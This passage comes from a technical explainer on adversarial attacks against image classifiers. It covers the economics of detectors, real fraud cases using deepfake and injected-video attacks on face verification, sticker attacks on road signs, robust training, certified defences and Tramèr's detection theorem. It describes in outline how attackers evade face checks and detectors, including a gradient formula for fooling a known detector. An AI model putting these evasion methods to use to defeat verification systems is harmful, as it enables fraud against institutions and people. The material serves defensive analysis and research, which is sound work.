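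| c_r | Cost of reviewing one flagged image | $2 |
| K | Cost per image of running the detector | $0 |

The left side is the average loss the detector prevents per image. The right side is the average cost of reviews of genuine images and attacks, plus the running cost. The formula assumes that the detector is equally likely to flag attacks that would have fooled the classifier and attacks that would not.

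With the example values, the detector prevents $0.40 of losses per image and costs $0.04, so its benefit is ten times its cost. If a successful attack cost only $100, the benefit would be $0.004 per image and the detector would lose money. The break-even loss is about $1,000 per successful attack.

At a loss of $10,000 per fraud, the detector would still break even if it caught only 8% of attacks, or if only one image in 100,000 were an attack. A mediocre detector can therefore be a good investment where each fraud is expensive. But d must be the detection rate for future attacks rather than for the supplier's test set, and attackers who know about a detector can often evade it.

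In the example, only about one flagged image in 250 is an attack, so reviewers may get bored and stop looking closely. If they recognised only half of the attacks, the benefit would fall to $0.20, which is still well above the cost.

A more serious omission is the harm to honest people the detector flags. If one in ten of them takes their business elsewhere, and each lost customer is worth $100, each false alarm costs $10 more on average, and the break-even loss rises from about $1,000 to about $6,000. In policing, a false alarm can lead to a stop, so the earlier argument for a fixed limit applies.

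The hardest number to find is p. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies regularly have experts relabel a random sample of classified images, which puts an upper limit on how common attacks are. By the rule of three, an audit of 3,000 images that finds no attack supports the claim that p is below one in 1,000. But if an attack would cost the company $10,000, the detector is worth having even when p is one in 100,000, and showing that p is below that would take an audit of about 300,000 images. Even then, the experts might overlook a good forgery. A company with large potential losses therefore can't dismiss the risk because a small audit found no attacks.

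### Evidence of real attacks

The most expensive known case is a tax fraud in China. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI weaknesses, describes two people who set up a shell company and got into a local government's tax system by deceiving its face recognition. Starting in 2018, they collected $77 million through false invoices. According to Raff and colleagues, the attackers used stolen photographs and deepfakes that imitated the responses of a live person.

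AVID files the case under "Adversarial Example", but it was an injection attack. The attackers supplied a moving picture of the right face, so they didn't need to make the software misread one. Checking that the video came from a real camera might have worked, but searching for tiny pixel changes would have been the wrong defence. The sum is also large enough to settle the cost question, since each forged login would have been worth $10,000 even if the fraud had needed 7,700 of them.

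The American non-profit MITRE keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some entries describe crimes and others describe tests, so they need careful reading. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of evidence for a technique. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means that a real attacker has used it. The July 2026 edition (MITRE ATLAS, 2026) also marks each case as an incident or an exercise. Many of the newer cases concern chatbots and software supply chains, not image classifiers.

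In one ATLAS case, a man claimed unemployment benefits in California under stolen identities. He obtained fake driving licences showing himself in wigs, then uploaded them with a selfie to the identity service ID.me. The software matched the selfie to the licence, and some of the claims went forward. The match was correct, since both pictures showed the same man, and the weak point was the check on the licence. A robust classifier would have made the same decision, and a detector of manipulated selfies would have had nothing to find.

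Another ATLAS case is much closer to the research literature. A team with a valid account on a commercial face identification service queried it to find out which people it could recognise. They then trained a substitute model on public data and used it to design a printed patch that made the service misidentify people. This was a test by security specialists, so it shows that the attack can work on a commercial product, but not that criminals use it.

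Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradient calculations. They then obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing pages, which imitate the websites of banks and other well-known brands. In July 2022 the software could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the others, which included the cropped and blurred pages mentioned earlier, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

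A 2021 competition suggests why attackers prefer such tricks. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winners submitted theirs last. A criminal might well prefer the quicker method, even though it would count as the weaker attack in most research papers because it used more queries.

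Simple attacks can still do harm. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector. Most of the pages the company supplied were badly made, and participants easily spotted some of these in the test, but the best ones deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts. A defender should therefore judge an attack by the harm it does rather than by its sophistication.

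More recent work hasn't overturned the finding about gradients, but it hasn't added much evidence either. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim and is about network intrusion detection, not images.

### Stickers on road signs

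Road signs are the best test of whether laboratory attacks work on finished products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 against recreations of three published attacks, which use stickers to make a sign undetectable. The researchers designed the stickers on two public sign-detection models, then drove the cars towards stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detection model, each tested three times.

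In 28 of the 30 cases, the sticker never worked, and in the other two it worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on models other than the ones they were designed for. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised every altered speed limit sign.

The owners of that car can take little reassurance from the low average, because an attacker who tested stickers on the car in advance would know which ones work. One of the two successful methods had worked less than 20% of the time in its original paper. The tests also took place at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons, on the roof of a car park. Three runs of each combination are too few to rule out a sticker that works one time in four.

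Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures is how the cars store signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign, although ordinary object tracking usually discards an object within three seconds.

This memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attacker has to prevent every detection during the approach. If the car had ten independent chances to detect the sign and a sticker prevented detection 90% of the time, the sign would stay hidden throughout the approach only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The memory also makes it easier to get the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. An image with a 10% chance of causing a false detection each time would succeed at least once in ten chances 65% of the time. When Wang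 and colleagues took this memory into account, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew everything about the model.

A car maker that tested only its classifier would therefore overestimate the danger from hidden signs and underestimate the danger from false signs. It should measure p, s and d for the whole car before buying a detector.

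### Attacks that nobody counts

A successful attack may leave no trace, so there could be few known cases because attackers hide well. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this possibility. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they write, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Draganovic and colleagues describe a commercial phishing detector that blocks pages with high scores, lets through those with low scores, and sends the ones in between to human analysts. A sample of the pages sent to analysts would miss the most skilful attacks, because those are good enough to get a low score.

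But the same argument could justify almost any defence against almost any threat. It carries more weight where a successful attack would go unnoticed. A bank eventually notices an unpaid loan and can look back at how the borrower opened the account, so years without such losses are real evidence that the risk is low. Police who scan a crowd have no similar way to discover attacks they missed, so a lack of known attacks is very little evidence of low risk.

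The other reason for caution is that AI is making some attacks cheaper. An attack is worth trying when the expected gain exceeds the cost of an attempt. If an attempt costs $500 and succeeds 10% of the time, only targets worth more than $5,000 are worth attacking. If the cost falls to $20, that threshold falls to $200. More applications become worth attacking, and p rises for those that already were.

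Cheap face-swapping software is having this effect on selfie checks. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examines 17 such tools and finds that many are still imperfect, but some can already impersonate a person in live video well enough to undermine remote identity checks. PromptRiskDB, which republishes records from MITRE ATLAS, describes an attacker who used a ready-made tool to generate a selfie video matching an identity document, fed it to the verification software in place of the camera feed, and got a verified account.

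Companies that sell defences also supply some of the evidence. According to SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025), staff at the biometrics company iProov used widely available software in a test environment to pass identity checks under a false name. In its own announcement, iProov (2025) calls the weakness "critical" and says it exposes users worldwide. The demonstration is evidence that the attack works, but it doesn't show how often criminals attempt it.

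ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says that face swaps made up 17.6% of deepfake identity fraud in 2025 and AI-generated documents 11.9%, and it expects AI-generated documents to increase about 40-fold in 2026. A bank can't get p from these figures either, because they describe deepfake fraud as a whole and p is the share of the bank's own applications that are fraudulent.

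Cheaper tools also help people who attack visual detectors. In *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me* (2024), Hao, Diwan and colleagues used an image generator to make phishing pages that got past such detectors. The 150 people tested spotted the pages 59% of the time, barely better than chance. Face swaps and generated pages don't depend on tiny pixel changes, so cheaper tools strengthen the case for detecting forged media much more than for detecting classic adversarial examples.

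### Cheaper safeguards

Other safeguards, such as the second factor in NIST's rules for face login, can stop many attacks before the classifier's weakness matters. For the Chinese tax system, Raff and colleagues suggest that officials could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key to prove their identity.

Such a safeguard can remove the need for a detector. In the $10,000 example, if a second factor stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, s falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The detector then prevents only $0.04 of losses per image, about the same as it costs. Before buying a detector, a company should estimate the losses that would remain with its other safeguards in place. It should also consider the burden those safeguards put on honest users, who lose phones and give up on slow registration.

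Query limits slow down an attacker who learns by trial and error, but they do little against someone who prepares the attack elsewhere. The team that printed the patch in the ATLAS case designed it on a substitute model, and a face-swap video may need only one attempt. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts, which is why Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card or other registration. A limit on a company's server doesn't help if the classifier runs on the attacker's phone. In another ATLAS case, researchers extracted working models from Android apps.

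A service can also give attackers less information. Raff and colleagues recommend that face recognition return only "match" or "no match", because a numerical score would help an attacker see which changes bring the face closer to a match. Regular retraining may stop an old attack from working, though weaknesses shared by different models can remain. Fixed rules, such as a delay before a new account can send large payments, limit the loss from a successful attack.

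These measures are least adequate for opening an account, where there may be no second factor yet and requiring an in-person visit may defeat the purpose of an online service. Raff and colleagues also make exceptions for governments, which face hostile states with large resources, for banks, where a successful attack is lucrative, and for companies whose models are used in other companies' products. They recommend that these organisations list the plausible attacks on each model and make the most exposed models robust, in addition to using safeguards outside the model.

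## Making the classifier robust or adding a detector

An organisation that expects attacks through the image can train its classifier to resist them, add a detector, or do both. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is not much easier than robust classification, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong with an image and doesn't have to recover the right answer. A detector that withstands every attack within some distance can be used to build a classifier that withstands every attack within half that distance, though the classifier would be far too slow to use.

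### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked images. For each training image, the software starts from a random point within the perturbation budget, works out which way to move each pixel value to increase the classifier's error, moves every value a small step that way, and pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. After perhaps ten such steps, it adjusts the network to give the altered image its correct label. Each adjustment changes the classifier, so the software has to make new attacks throughout training. With ten attack steps per image, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

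In symbols, the software looks for network settings θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x'),\,c(x)\big)\Big],$$

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two images, and the average is over training images. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The software can only approximate the maximum, so a classifier that resists the attacks from its training could still fall to a stronger one. Tramèr nevertheless calls adversarial training the only defence without a mathematical guarantee that has stood the test of time. A popular variant, TRADES, trains on the unaltered image for accuracy and adds a penalty if the classifier's answer changes under attack. The weight of the penalty sets the balance between the two aims.

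### Certified defences

A certified defence proves that no change within the budget can alter the classifier's answer for a particular image. One method replaces each pixel value with a range, such as 0.50 plus or minus 0.03, and carries the ranges through the network's arithmetic. If the lowest possible score for the chosen label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no attack within the budget can succeed. The ranges tend to widen at every layer, so the method often fails to certify an image that is safe.

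Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2019, takes a vote instead. As Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) explain in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, the software classifies several altered copies of the image and returns the most common label. In Cohen's version the alterations are random noise. A small change by an attacker hardly affects the mix of noisy copies, so it hardly affects the vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies, more than half, get the winning label, then no change with a Euclidean length below

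$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, R is 0.32. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, that is a change of only about 1.5/255 in each. The software also has to estimate p from a sample, often of many thousands of copies, so certifying an image is slow and the guarantee carries a small chance of error.

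A certificate shows that a classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct, so tests of certified defences count only images that are both certified and correctly classified. In Tramèr's comparison, a certified classifier had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, while the best adversarially trained one had about 79% accuracy under attack at the same budget. The 39% is a guaranteed minimum, whereas a better attack might lower the 79%.

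### Current robust accuracy and its price

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model on each benchmark as of July 2026. The last column gives the average loss of accuracy on ordinary images across all the robust models for that benchmark, compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

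| Benchmark and budget | Best ordinary classifier, ordinary images | Most robust classifier, ordinary images | Most robust classifier, under attack | Average loss from robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

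The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so progress there has stalled, although someone may have done better without submitting a model. Recent gains on CIFAR-10 have also required a lot of data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a robust accuracy of 73.7%, less than two points below the current record. It used a large network trained on 500 million samples, with seven synthetic images for every real one, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

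The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of ordinary images, about 13 times as many as the best ordinary classifier. Some of that difference comes from the design of the networks, so the last column is a fairer measure of how much robust training raises the error rate. For most comparisons outside ImageNet, nobody has published a figure for the exact network, so the column uses a related one and is only approximate.

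Some loss of ordinary accuracy may be unavoidable when making a classifier robust. An ordinary classifier can add up thousands of faint clues, each slightly more often right than wrong, and an attacker can reverse all of them at once with a small change to the image. A robust classifier has to ignore such clues. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that for certain tasks this forces a trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy.

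These figures allow a more realistic version of the earlier break-even calculation, which assumed that a robust classifier does as well on attacked images as on any others. Let ρ be its robust accuracy, z the ordinary accuracy it gives up, p the share of images that attackers have altered, and r how many times worse an attacker's success is than an ordinary mistake. If every attack on the ordinary classifier succeeds, the robust one is the cheaper choice when

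$$r>\frac{(1-p)\,z}{p\,\rho}.$$

The average robust ImageNet model loses 8.5 points of accuracy on unaltered images and has a robust accuracy of 46.7%. If attackers alter 1% of the images, using the robust model is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least 18 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That figure rises to about 1,800 if they alter one image in 10,000. A successful attack might do that much harm to a bank, but not to a photo library.

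### Robust risk with detection

Comparing a robust classifier with a detector requires a measure that covers both. Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one system f, which outputs either a label or ⊥, meaning that it rejects the image. The robust risk with detection at distance ε is

$$\Pr\big\{f(x)\neq c(x)\ \text{ or some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon \text{ has } f(x')\notin\{c(x),\bot\}\big\}.$$

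The system succeeds on an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget. Rejecting the original counts as a failure, so a detector that rejects everything fails on every image. For a classifier that never rejects, the failure rate equals robust risk, which is one minus robust accuracy.

### From a detector to a classifier

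Suppose a system D, made up of a classifier and a detector, has a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. Tramèr builds a new classifier G from it, which handles an incoming image z as follows:

1. Run D on z. If D gives a label, output that label.
2. If D rejects z, search for an image z′ within ε/2 of z that D accepts, and output D's label for z′. If no such image exists, output a random label.

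The theorem is that G has a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. To prove it, suppose D succeeds on an image x and an attacker moves x to some z at most ε/2 away. If D accepts z, it labels z correctly, because D never gives a wrong label within ε of x.

If D rejects z, then G begins its search. The search has something to find, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and D accepts x. G may come across a different accepted image z′ first, but this does no harm. By the triangle inequality, which states that a direct route is never longer than a detour,

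$$d(x,z')\;\le\; d(x,z)+d(z,z')\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon.$$

So z′ is also within ε of x, and since D accepts z′, D's label for it is right. G therefore gives the right answer wherever the attacker moves x. This holds for every image on which D succeeds, so G fails on at most a share β of images. G is also at least as accurate as D on ordinary images, since it copies every label D gives.

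The budget halves because the search radius must be at least as large as the attack distance to guarantee finding x, and the two can't add up to more than ε.

The search also makes G unusable in practice. With a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to try. Searching with gradients would be faster, but it can miss an accepted image.

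The argument closely resembles one from the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver gets a string such as 010 and knows there was an error. If the receiver assumes that at most one digit flipped, the original must have been 000. The code can therefore detect up to two errors and correct one. In Tramèr's version, the original image is the valid message, the altered image is the garbled one, and the search for a nearby accepted image is the correction.

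### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier with a robust risk of β at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector. The detector gets the classifier's label for the incoming image, then searches within ε/2 of that image for any image the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the incoming image. Otherwise, it outputs the label.

Suppose the original classifier is robust at ε/2 on an image x. It then labels every image within ε/2 of x correctly, so the search around x finds no disagreement and the new system labels x correctly. Now suppose an attacker moves x to z, up to ε away. Some image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the classifier mislabels z, the search around z can find this halfway image, whose label differs, and the system rejects z. The new system's robust risk with detection at distance ε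 is therefore at most β. Tramèr states the result for any distance measure, but this step requires a halfway point, which always exists under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms.

This detector is less accurate on ordinary images than the classifier it came from. It rejects every ordinary image within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so its accuracy on ordinary images equals the classifier's robust accuracy. For the best CIFAR-10 model in the table, accuracy on ordinary images would fall from 93.6% to 75.3%, because the detector would reject about 18% of all ordinary images even though the classifier labels them correctly. By comparison, the detector in the earlier fraud example flagged 2% of genuine images.

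A practical version of this construction uses a certified classifier and rejects any image that the classifier can't certify. It needs no exhaustive search, but it also rejects some safe images.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a research team announced a classifier with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, specialists would be sceptical, because the best known figure is about 79%. By the theorem, a claim of 90% at 8/255 for a system that may reject altered images implies the first claim, even though it sounds more modest. The only difference is that the resulting classifier would be slow.

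Papers on detectors often report false positive and false negative rates instead of robust risk with detection. An image can cause a failure because the classifier mislabels the original, because the detector flags the original, or because an altered copy gets past the detector. The share of images with at least one of these failures can't exceed the sum of the separate shares:

$$\text{robust risk with detection}\;\le\;\text{FPR}+\text{FNR}+\text{ordinary error}.$$

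For example, a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021 had a false positive rate of up to 20% and a false negative rate of up to 19% on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 distance of 4.0. The classifier's ordinary error was 5%. These errors total at most 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy with detection was at least 56%. This implies that a classifier with 56% robust accuracy exists at a distance of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that distance.

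The sum can count an image twice, so the real claim may be even stronger. But the bound holds only if the false negative rate is measured against the strongest attack within the budget, and most of the papers report it for a fixed set of attacks. Tramèr works out what would follow if each detector worked as well as its paper reports.

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The table shows six of Tramèr's comparisons, including two from the detectors that did not imply such a classifier.

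| Images | Detector's budget | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

The first row is a 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues. Its 75% at a distance of 2.9 implies 75% at 1.45, two and a half times the best known result. Raghuram and colleagues reported an even stranger result for handwritten digits, with good detection at a distance of 8.9, which is greater than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace a 3 with a real image of an 8, and no detector could detect the change.

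Classifiers have improved since 2022, but at least two of these claims still imply a classifier more robust than any on the leaderboard in 2026. The claim in the third row, for a 2018 detector by Lee and colleagues, implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. The best classifier on the leaderboard has 75.3% at 8/255, and it can't do better at 10/255 because the larger budget includes every attack in the smaller one. The first ImageNet claim implies 76% at 5/255, while the best ImageNet model on the leaderboard has 62.1% at 4/255.

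It is much more likely that these teams overestimated their detectors than that they made a breakthrough in robust classification without noticing. Most of them had not tried adaptive attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors. This check can cast doubt on a claim but can't confirm one. The claim of 66% at 8/255 is consistent with what classifiers could do, but it could still be false.

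Certified systems are a useful comparison because their certified accuracy can't overstate their robustness. In 2021, Sheikholeslami and colleagues certified a detector at 37% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, close to the 39% for the certified classifier at 4/255. With both budgets doubled, the detector was at 32% and the classifier at 33%. We would expect this pattern from the theorem. The results also give an idea of how much rejection helps, since at 8/255 the detector's figure was 4 percentage points higher than the classifier's.

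### Limits of the theorem

A slow robust classifier might be much easier to build than a fast one. If so, a good detector could exist without implying any breakthrough that matters in practice. Tramèr doubts this, because robust classifiers seem to lack data, not computation. Adversarially trained networks can already resist attacks on every CIFAR-10 training image and still fail on new ones. Later work weakens this argument a little. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* found that larger training runs raised robust accuracy, and that a network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7%, so computation can apparently replace some of the missing data. But that computation happens during training, while G does its extra work on each new image. The check therefore still gives good reason to suspect a claim, though it can't prove the claim wrong.

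Gluch and Goldwasser later proved that detection is equivalent to mitigation, a weaker goal than robust classification that lets the system flag an input as well as answer it. Their proof needs neither a slow search nor a limit on the size of the change. A detector provides mitigation because the system can return the classifier's label together with the detector's flag. Conversely, a detector can run the mitigation and flag the input if the mitigation flags it or gives a different answer from the classifier. The proof doesn't turn a detector into a classifier that always answers, so it doesn't settle whether the slow search is necessary.

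The theorem doesn't apply to patches, such as stickers on road signs. Researchers usually measure a patch by how many adjoining pixels it covers. Suppose an attacker alters a small patch in one corner of an image, and G's search then alters another in the opposite corner. Together the two changes don't form one small patch, so a detector's guarantee against single patches doesn't cover the image that the search finds. The proof fails because it relies on the triangle inequality, which doesn't hold here. Detecting patches may therefore be much easier than classifying images correctly despite them.

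The theorem also assumes that the attacker finds the worst image within the budget, which many attackers can't do. Someone who reuses a published attack may not know that there is a detector or how to get past it. If most attackers use well-known attacks, a detector that recognises only those attacks could be worth adding, by the earlier calculation, even if its robust risk with detection is close to 100%.

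Finally, a robust classifier is no substitute for a detector when the classifier isn't the part that fails, as in the Chinese tax fraud.

### When to decline

Whether a classifier should reject an image or answer depends on what happens after a rejection. A bank that rejects a selfie can ask for another or invite the applicant to a branch, but a car that rejects a road sign still has to choose a speed. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an altered 60 speed limit sign, where a rejection may force a person to step in. Chow's rule accounts for these consequences through its penalty for rejecting, but it also relies on the classifier's confidence, which an attacker can manipulate.

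Robust risk with detection doesn't count the rejection of an altered image as an error, which can make a poor system look good. Chen and colleagues tested a method called CCAT on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.4. It rejected only 1.8% of ordinary images and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. But they could make it reject 99.3% of the test images with changes of 0.02 or less. An attacker could use such changes to stop honest customers from using a service.

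They propose charging for rejections according to the size of the change. Rejecting an untouched image costs as much as a wrong label, and the charge falls as the change grows. One version, for a change of size r, is

$$\left(1-\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^t,$$

where a higher t makes the charge fall faster. The attacker then picks whichever costs the defender more, a wrong label or a rejection.

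A system can limit how many ordinary images it rejects by rejecting only images close to a decision boundary. Suppose every ordinary image is correctly labelled and at least 0.75ε from the boundary, and the system rejects anything within 0.25ε of it. If an attacker moves an image by less than 0.5ε, it stays outside the rejection zone and the system still labels it correctly. An attacker who uses the whole budget of ε can push an image at most 0.25ε past the boundary, so the system rejects any image that crosses. A classifier without a reject option could mislabel that image.

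Widening the zone to 0.5ε gives Tramèr's detector, which catches attacks on images only 0.5ε from the boundary but may reject some of those images after the slightest change. A designer who knows how harmful a rejection is can choose a width in between.

### Classifiers trained with a reject option

Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a practical method called CPR. It starts with an adversarially trained classifier and attacks each incoming image in ten small steps, changing no pixel value by more than 0.0055, or about 1.4/255. If the label changes, the system rejects the image. They chose that limit so the system would reject about 5% of the ordinary images it labels correctly. The ten steps make each answer require more than ten times as much computation.

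They tested CPR on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with attacks designed to defeat it. At a budget of 8/255, a TRADES classifier with CPR had a robust accuracy with detection of 57.1%, compared with 50.0% for one that rejected images based on low confidence alone. At 16/255, twice the budget used in training, the figures were 21.9% and 15.1%. CCAT had 27.7% at 8/255. When rejecting an image changed by up to a twentieth of the budget also counted as a failure, CCAT's result fell to zero, while CPR's hardly changed.

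The reject option thus added about seven points at 8/255. The best classifier on the leaderboard reaches 75.3% at that budget without rejecting anything, so a designer may gain more from a stronger classifier than from a better rule for rejecting images. A designer can also combine the two, since CPR can use any robust classifier as its base.

Other designs train the network itself to reject inputs it shouldn't answer. *Learning to Verify* (2026) mentions networks with separate outputs for the label and for the decision to reject. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, found that ordinary adversarial training doesn't reliably produce this ability. Some methods raised robust accuracy but made the classifier worse at ranking its answers by uncertainty, so more of its mistakes came with high confidence. In one test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, three leading methods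 could answer 26%, 23% and 18% of attacked images while keeping the error rate among those answers to 5%.

The paper's own method, EV-AT, has the network output an amount of evidence for each label instead of just a probability. The system adds one to each amount, then divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. If there are three labels, with evidence of 8 for "cat" and none for the other two, the results are 9, 1 and 1, so "cat" gets a probability of 9/11, or 82%. With no evidence for any label, each gets a probability of one third, and the system rejects the image as too uncertain. The attack used in training is designed to distort the evidence as much as possible, not just to change the label, and the network is penalised for the distortion.

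EV-AT's accuracy, averaged over ordinary and attacked images, was 71.8%, against 70.3% for the best of the older methods. Sournac and colleagues also measured the share of all images that a classifier both answers and gets wrong, averaged over every possible cut-off for rejection. EV-AT reduced this from 7.7% to 6.5%. The improvement may be smaller against an attacker who knows about the reject option. AutoAttack, their main test, tries to change the label. An attacker who knows about the reject option would also try to make the wrong answer look certain, as Chen and colleagues did in their tests of CPR.

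The operator of a deployed system doesn't know which images attackers have altered, so the system has to apply the same cut-off to every image. A cut-off strict enough to keep errors to 5% on attacked images will also reject some ordinary ones, and attackers can add to the reviewers' work by sending images they expect the system to reject. The operator therefore needs enough reviewers for a day with many attacks, or a safe default for images nobody has time to check.

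## How detectors of altered images work

A detector gives each image a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Detectors differ in what they measure. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) compares eight detectors on four image datasets, and researchers have published many more since. Most of the newer ones combine or refine a few older ideas.

Researchers often compare detectors by AUC, the area under a curve that plots attacks caught against false alarms. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean (unaltered) one, so guessing gives 50%. Because AUC averages over every possible threshold and a working detector uses only one, a detector with a high AUC may still raise too many false alarms. Tramèr's theorem also gives reason to doubt any claim that a detector catches nearly all attacks, so it matters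 which attacks each team tried.

### A second network trained on attacked images

The most direct approach is to train a network to recognise attacked images from many examples. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) first trained an ordinary classifier and froze it. They then made an attacked copy of every training image, attached a small second network to one of the classifier's layers, and trained it to output the probability that an image was an attacked copy. The second network reuses what the classifier has already computed, so it adds little computation when the system runs. Making the attacked copies takes the most computation.

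The CIFAR-10 test used equal numbers of original and attacked images. The detector sorted over 80% of them correctly for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and over 90% for attacks that cut it below 10%. People could not see any of the changes. For most attacks, the detector worked best when attached to a middle layer of the classifier. On ten ImageNet classes, it usually sorted at least 85% of images correctly, but it did no better than chance on one attack limited to small changes. A detector trained on a stronger version of that attack sorted 78% correctly on the weak version, so the weak attack did leave a trace that the first detector had failed to learn.

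The approach assumes that future attacks will resemble those used in training. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on large changes did poorly on small ones, and detectors trained on a one-step attack did poorly on attacks with several steps. The reverse worked better in both cases. Detectors trained on DeepFool, an attack that moves an image toward the nearest decision boundary, did poorly against other attacks when tested on CIFAR-10 but well when tested on the ImageNet classes. A designer therefore can't assume that a detector's pattern of transfer between attacks on one set of images will hold for another.

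Metzen and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows the detector's settings. At each step, the attack moves the pixels in the direction

$$(1-\sigma)\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x J_{\text{cls}})+\sigma\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x J_{\text{det}}),$$

where J_cls is the classifier's error, J_det is the detector's error, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. The weight σ sets how much effort goes into fooling the detector. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, the detector was close to chance while the classifier got fewer than 30% of the images right. Training the detector on fresh attacks of this kind, with σ chosen at random, raised its accuracy above 70% for every σ. That is much better than chance, but if the mistakes fell equally on both kinds of image, a detector with 70% accuracy would still flag 30% of honest users. Other researchers soon defeated many early detectors with stronger attacks.

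### Distances in the classifier's internal features

A classifier's last layers summarise an image as a list of numbers, often several hundred, called features. Clean images of the same kind have similar features. An attack that changes the label has to change the features too, and may produce a combination that clean images rarely have. A detector can measure how unusual the combination is without having been trained on attacks.

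One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)},$$

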